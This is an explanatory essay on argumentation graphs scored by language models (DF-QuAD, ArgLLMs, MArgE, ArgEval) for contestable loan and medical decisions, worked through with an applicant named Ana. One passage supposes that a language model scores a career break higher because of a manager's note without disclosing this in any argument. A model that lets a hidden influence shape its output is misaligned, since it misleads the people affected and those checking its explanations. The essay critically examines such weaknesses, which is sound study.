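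Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), however, found in *'Just like I thought'* that explanations had no effect on police officers' trust in AI recommendations. The officers followed advice that agreed with their own professional judgment. The study wasn't specifically about argumentation, but Ana's appeal might face the same problem. A loan officer who already considers career breaks risky may look for a reason to doubt the letter from Ana's employer, and the framework will accept any attack the loan officer enters.

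## Arguments with numerical weights, and language models that supply them

A grounded extension either includes an argument or leaves it out. That suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ana's letter proves parental leave. But many considerations in a loan decision are only partial evidence. A recent career break may make repayment slightly less likely and a steady salary slightly more likely, without either defeating the other. Weighted argument graphs give every argument a number so that a program can balance them.

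### Balancing arguments with a formula

The usual kind of weighted graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It has four parts:

⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩

A is the set of arguments, R⁻ lists which arguments attack which, and R⁺ lists which support which. The function τ gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength.

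Much of the recent work uses a formula called DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose final strength is just their base score. For any other argument, it first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of the attackers into one number:

a = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Two attackers with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is more than either alone but can never exceed 1. If there are no attackers, a is 0. The supporters' combined strength, s, comes from the same calculation. The formula then moves the base score b down or up:

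- If a is at least s, the final strength is b − b × (a − s).
- If s is greater than a, the final strength is b + (1 − b) × (s − a).

Suppose Ana's lender now uses such a graph, and approves her loan if the final score of the claim "Ana will repay" is above 0.5. The claim has a base score of 0.5. "She had a recent career break" attacks it with a strength of 0.6, and "she has a steady salary" supports it with a strength of 0.4. The attacker is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the lender refuses the loan.

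Ana replies that the break was parental leave. This argument has a base score of 0.8 and attacks the argument about the break, whose strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The salary argument is now stronger than the break argument by 0.28, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.64, and the lender approves the loan.

The 0.64 is a strength, not a 64% chance that she will repay. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which scores arguments in a similar graph, warns that such strengths are for comparison and are not calibrated probabilities. So a bank that needs a 70% chance of repayment can't just compare 0.64 with 0.70. The framework also has no method for setting base scores, so a person or a system has to assign them.

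### Letting a language model write the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave that job to a language model. Their system checks whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments in total, counting the claim.
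2. A second prompt asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. The prompt tells it to consider accuracy as well as relevance. These numbers become the base scores.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength. The system answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

The claim also needs a base score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

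The researchers tested the system on 500 claims about common misconceptions, 500 that take several steps of reasoning and 500 from medical exams. Half the claims in each set were true. They compared the system with asking the model directly and with letting it reason step by step before answering. The table gives some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, for the version with one argument on each side.

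| Model and claims | Direct question | Step by step | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, misconceptions | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

Some version of the argument system was the most accurate method in only six of the 22 combinations of model and claims. The researchers call its accuracy comparable to that of step-by-step reasoning, which is fair for the version that starts from the model's own estimate. The models date from 2024, and most were small even then, so a lender can't use these figures to judge how well a current model would do.

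The last two columns show that starting from the model's own estimate improved accuracy by almost six percentage points on average. But adding one argument on each side was only about a third of a point more accurate, on average, than asking the model for that estimate without any arguments. So most of the accuracy came from the model's initial estimate for the claim, and the graph contains no reasons for that estimate.

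This could easily hurt Ana. If a language model gave the claim "Ana will repay" a starting weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, her reply about parental leave would raise it only to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.28 = 0.496. She would still be refused, even though she had answered the only objection on record.

### Several models and one scorer

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses several models to try to get better arguments. Three small open models each write up to three arguments about the claim, choosing whether to support or attack it. The program merges the results into one graph and can combine arguments with nearly the same meaning. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scores each argument for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD then calculates the claim's final strength from the scores and the graph.

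They used claims from the same three collections. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| MArgE, neutral start, one layer of arguments | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini also rates the claim, two layers | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

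When claims started out neutral, merging the arguments beat a majority vote on two of the three sets. But the largest gain, about 13 percentage points on average, again came from letting a model rate the claim itself. On the medical claims, GPT-4o mini did better without the small models' arguments. Ng and colleagues suspect the small models lacked medical knowledge.

A lender might therefore choose carefully which models write the arguments, since adding more models with little knowledge of the subject doesn't help.

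### One correction for many cases

Both systems build a new graph for every claim, so a correction to Ana's graph wouldn't carry over to the next parent's. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, instead builds one general graph for each possible decision and reuses it.

A language model first reads the relevant policy documents and writes arguments for and against each option, each with a condition specifying which cases it applies to. For a new case, the model only has to extract the facts. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. In a lender's general graph, "the break was parental leave" could attack the argument about career breaks whenever an applicant's file records parental leave. If Ana got this argument added, it would also help later applicants who had taken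 parental leave.

The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients, giving 3,240 recommendations to check. The correct answers came from a set of rules that an oncologist helped write and also reviewed. The marking was lenient, since a score of 0.6 counted as right whether the correct answer was "recommended" or "maybe recommended".

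Results depended heavily on the settings. With OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, the eight versions of ArgEval matched between 44% and 85% of the correct answers, while the same model matched 87.8% when asked directly. With a model from the Qwen family, the best version of ArgEval matched 88.2%, compared with 86.3% when the model was asked directly. ArgEval also needed much less computation, because the model did most of its work once instead of for every patient.

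The researchers then corrected a middling version of ArgEval using a single patient, for whom it had wrongly ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. They changed some base scores in the radiotherapy graph and clarified the definitions of two facts that determine whether surgery is safe. The match rate over all patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 recommendations.

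This is good evidence that one correction can improve many decisions. But the test was favourable, because the researchers knew the right answers and the invented patients differed in only five characteristics, so many of them shared the same problem. The corrected system was also only three recommendations better than asking the model directly. A bad correction would affect just as many decisions. If a loan officer raised the score for career breaks from 0.6 to 0.9 after one borrower defaulted, the change would count against every later applicant with a break.

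### Working backwards from the result

Someone who thinks a result is wrong may not know which number to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) offers a method that starts from the desired result and finds changes that produce it. The method leaves the base scores alone and gives each attack and support a weight from 0 to 1. The program multiplies an argument's strength by this weight before passing it on. The base score expresses how believable an argument is, and the weight expresses how relevant it is to the point it attacks or supports.

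To find how sensitive the result is to a weight, the program changes that weight by a tiny amount, recalculates the result and divides the change in the result by the change in the weight. After doing this for every weight, it adjusts them all to move the result towards the target, changing the most influential weights the most. It repeats these steps until the result is within 0.01 of the target.

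In Ana's graph, all weights are 1 and the claim stands at 0.64. Its sensitivity is 0.24 to the weight of parental leave, 0.20 to that of the salary and −0.06 to that of the career break. Suppose the lender would rather not lend to her and asks for a result of 0.45. Moving each weight by exactly its sensitivity, but never above 1, gets there in two rounds:

| | Career break | Steady salary | Parental leave | Claim |
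|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| After one round | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| After two rounds | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The lender could now write to Ana that it had accepted her evidence, but that under its weighting parental leave counts for about half and salary for 60%. Every number would be correct, but the lender would have chosen them all to justify a refusal it had already decided on.

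The same method can correct a real mistake. Before Ana replied, the lender refused her with the claim at 0.40. If a regulator decided that career breaks were only half as relevant to repayment as the lender had assumed, it could set that weight to 0.5, and the claim would rise to 0.55.

The calculation is the same for both uses, and many sets of weights produce the same result. For example, leaving the salary at full weight and cutting parental leave to 0.21 also gives 0.45. The test is whether there was a reason for the new weights before anyone knew how they would affect Ana. A regulator could require the lender to use the same weights for all applicants and to publish how many past decisions they would have changed. Weights invented to refuse one person would then probably produce other refusals that the lender would find hard to defend.

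Changing the weights can't produce every result. Yin and colleagues prove that it can produce any result between a minimum and a maximum, and show how to find both. For Ana, the minimum is 0.20, when only the career break counts, and the maximum is 0.70, when only the salary counts. In their example, a user wants to lower a film's rating from 0.827 to 0.3. By their figures, changing the weights couldn't bring it below about 0.78, because most of the rating comes from the film's base score, so the user would have to dispute that score instead.

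Their program hit its target in every test on randomly generated graphs, usually in well under a second. The target was always the middle of the attainable range, and no people took part. The tests therefore show that the search works, but not that the new weights are better than the old.

### What "faithful" covers

Freedman and colleagues call their system's explanations faithful and compare the graph to a decision tree, which also shows how it reaches its result. A later paper, *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), uses the more careful phrase "procedural faithfulness by construction".

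The claim is right about the final calculation. Given the scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives 0.40, and anyone can check this by hand. A language model's written reasoning offers no such assurance, since it may not be what produced the answer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that with DF-QuAD, adding an argument on a claim's side, or raising the score of one, never weakens the claim. Such an edit may still have no effect. If the lender's graph also contained an attacker with a strength of 1, Ana's reply about parental leave would not change the claim's strength.

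But the graph doesn't explain why the model scored the career break at 0.6, or why it raised the break at all. The branch manager's note in Ana's file said "I'd turn this one down." A language model that read the note might score the career break at 0.6 instead of 0.3 without mentioning the note in any argument. With a score of 0.3, the claim would have reached 0.55 and she would have got the loan. The graph would correctly show that the career break decided the outcome, but not that the note had raised its score.

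The comparison with a decision tree is weak for the same reason. A tree for Ana's loan uses facts she can check against her own papers, such as whether she had a recent break, but she has nothing to check 0.6 against.

The 2026 paper by Freedman and colleagues gives evidence that scores can lead to more accurate verdicts but may not reflect the quality of the arguments. The researchers trained a model to score arguments so that the formula's verdict on a claim ("true", "false" or "uncertain") would be correct more often. On one set of claims, accuracy rose from 58.5% with untrained scores to 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for the best direct method. They also measured how closely the scores ranked arguments in the expected order of quality, where 1 means perfect agreement. The untrained scores reached 0.878, but those of the most accurate model reached only 0.709.

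So the training improved the verdicts but made the scores a worse measure of each argument's quality. Extra training on argument quality raised the ranking result to 0.921, but accuracy on those claims fell back to 58.4%. On a second set of claims, the extra training made almost no difference to accuracy. A lender that trained its scorer only to predict repayment might get accurate decisions, but with graphs that mislead applicants about which arguments mattered on their merits.

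### How easily the result changes

The 2026 paper also measured how much scores vary when the same argument is reworded. For the untrained model, the typical spread was about 0.11. When the claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the outcome depends only on which argument scores higher, so a spread of that size can change the decision. If rewording lowered the score of Ana's career break from 0.60 to 0.49 and raised that of her salary from 0.40 to 0.51, the claim would rise from 0.40 to 0.51, and she would get the loan with no new facts.

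How the numbers are obtained also matters. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) compared asking a model for its confidence with three more elaborate methods, such as measuring how much its answers vary when it repeats a task. For GPT-4o mini on the claims about misconceptions, with a neutral start, asking gave 74.8% correct answers, while one of the elaborate methods gave 51.2%, barely better than chance. Asking was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 settings, although the models were small and each test ran only once.

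Comparing arguments may be more dependable than giving each one a number. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), language models judged pairs of arguments, and at most 7.75% of their judgments differed across three runs. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to turn a ranking into base scores. In its example, a robot feeding a patient narrowly chooses to feed quickly (0.505 against 0.5) when all arguments have a base score of 0.5, but chooses to feed slowly (0.54 against 0.45) when arguments about safety have higher base scores.

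Ranking arguments by strength doesn't determine their exact scores. Suppose everybody agrees that Ana's parental leave is the strongest argument, her career break the next and her salary the weakest. Evenly spaced scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 bring the claim to 0.525, while 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 bring it to 0.49. Both sets follow the agreed order, but Ana gets the loan only with the first.

Even if everyone agreed on every score, they might disagree about the formula. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, set out DF-QuAD and three rivals, all of which other researchers use, and complain that they can give very different results. Ana's original scores, put into all four, show the problem:

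| Formula | Claim before her reply | Career break after her reply | Claim after her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.400 | 0.120 | 0.640 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.481 | 0.366 | 0.501 |
| MLP-based (modelled on a neural network) | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.499 |
| Euler-based | 0.468 | 0.496 | 0.484 |

All four formulas lead to refusal at first. After the applicant's reply, two lead to approval and two to refusal, mainly because they differ in how much an argument of strength 0.8 weakens one of strength 0.6. DF-QuAD removes four-fifths of the attacked argument's strength, while the Euler-based formula removes less than a fifth.

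Alfano and colleagues propose new formulas that avoid some odd results of existing ones. For example, if an argument has a base score of 1, attacks can't weaken it under the MLP-based and Euler-based formulas, but under DF-QuAD a single attacker with a strength of 1 reduces it to 0. Checking for such results can rule out some formulas, but it can't determine how much a lender should let parental leave offset a career break. That is a policy question, and choosing a formula partly answers it without any discussion.

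### False arguments and who may edit the graph

A well-written argument can score highly and still be false. Ng and colleagues compared MArgE with a method in which one model argues for the correct answer, another argues against it, and GPT-4o mini judges the debate. On the claims about misconceptions, the judge was right 84% of the time when Llama defended the truth against Phi, but only 59% when they swapped sides. Without any debate, GPT-4o mini was right 80% of the time. MArgE was right about 82% of the time with the same two models. This suggests that a persuasive opponent has less influence when arguments are scored one at a time.

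In one example from the 2026 paper by Freedman and colleagues, the scorer gave two apparently made-up arguments only 0.05 each. A language model can score arguments this way when they rely on general knowledge, such as how many Americans go to college, but its training data won't show whether Ana took parental leave. An applicant who invented the leave could describe it as convincingly as Ana does, and that argument might also score 0.8. Freedman and colleagues leave it to future work to tie arguments to outside evidence. For a loan, the employer's letter should affect the score more than the wording of the argument does.

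*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web tool that lets users upload documents, change an argument's score with a slider, add their own arguments, and choose among three formulas. The tool serves one user at a time, which is fine for someone thinking through a question alone. In a dispute, Ana would move the slider for the career break to 0, the lender would move it back up, and the result would depend on who moved it last.

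Adding arguments can have the same effect as moving the sliders, so restricting the sliders wouldn't be enough. After Ana's reply, the lender could add three weak attacking arguments at 0.2 each: that gaps suggest unstable income, that unstable income makes budgeting harder, and that people with gaps may have more gaps in future. All three express the same worry, but the formula counts them separately, and the claim falls from 0.64 to 0.43. MArgE's option to merge similar arguments addresses this padding, although a program may not recognise every repetition.

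Giving each side its own language model might make the contest more even. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), each speaker in a debate has an agent that writes arguments from that speaker's point of view, and DF-QuAD or a weighted version of it evaluates them. The agents may also add reasons from the model's own knowledge. These reasons could help an applicant who doesn't know which exceptions to raise, but Ana would need to approve what her agent submitted, since it might make false claims about her.

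It would be sensible to let both sides add arguments and evidence but let neither set the scores. An independent reviewer could score the arguments without seeing the decision, using a formula and threshold that the lender had fixed in advance. The record could show who changed what. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* likewise calls for independent adjudication, to test whether scores are repeatable and whether they improve decisions. If two reviewers scored Ana's career break at 0.3 and 0.7, the lender would know that its policy on career breaks was too vague for any formula to apply.
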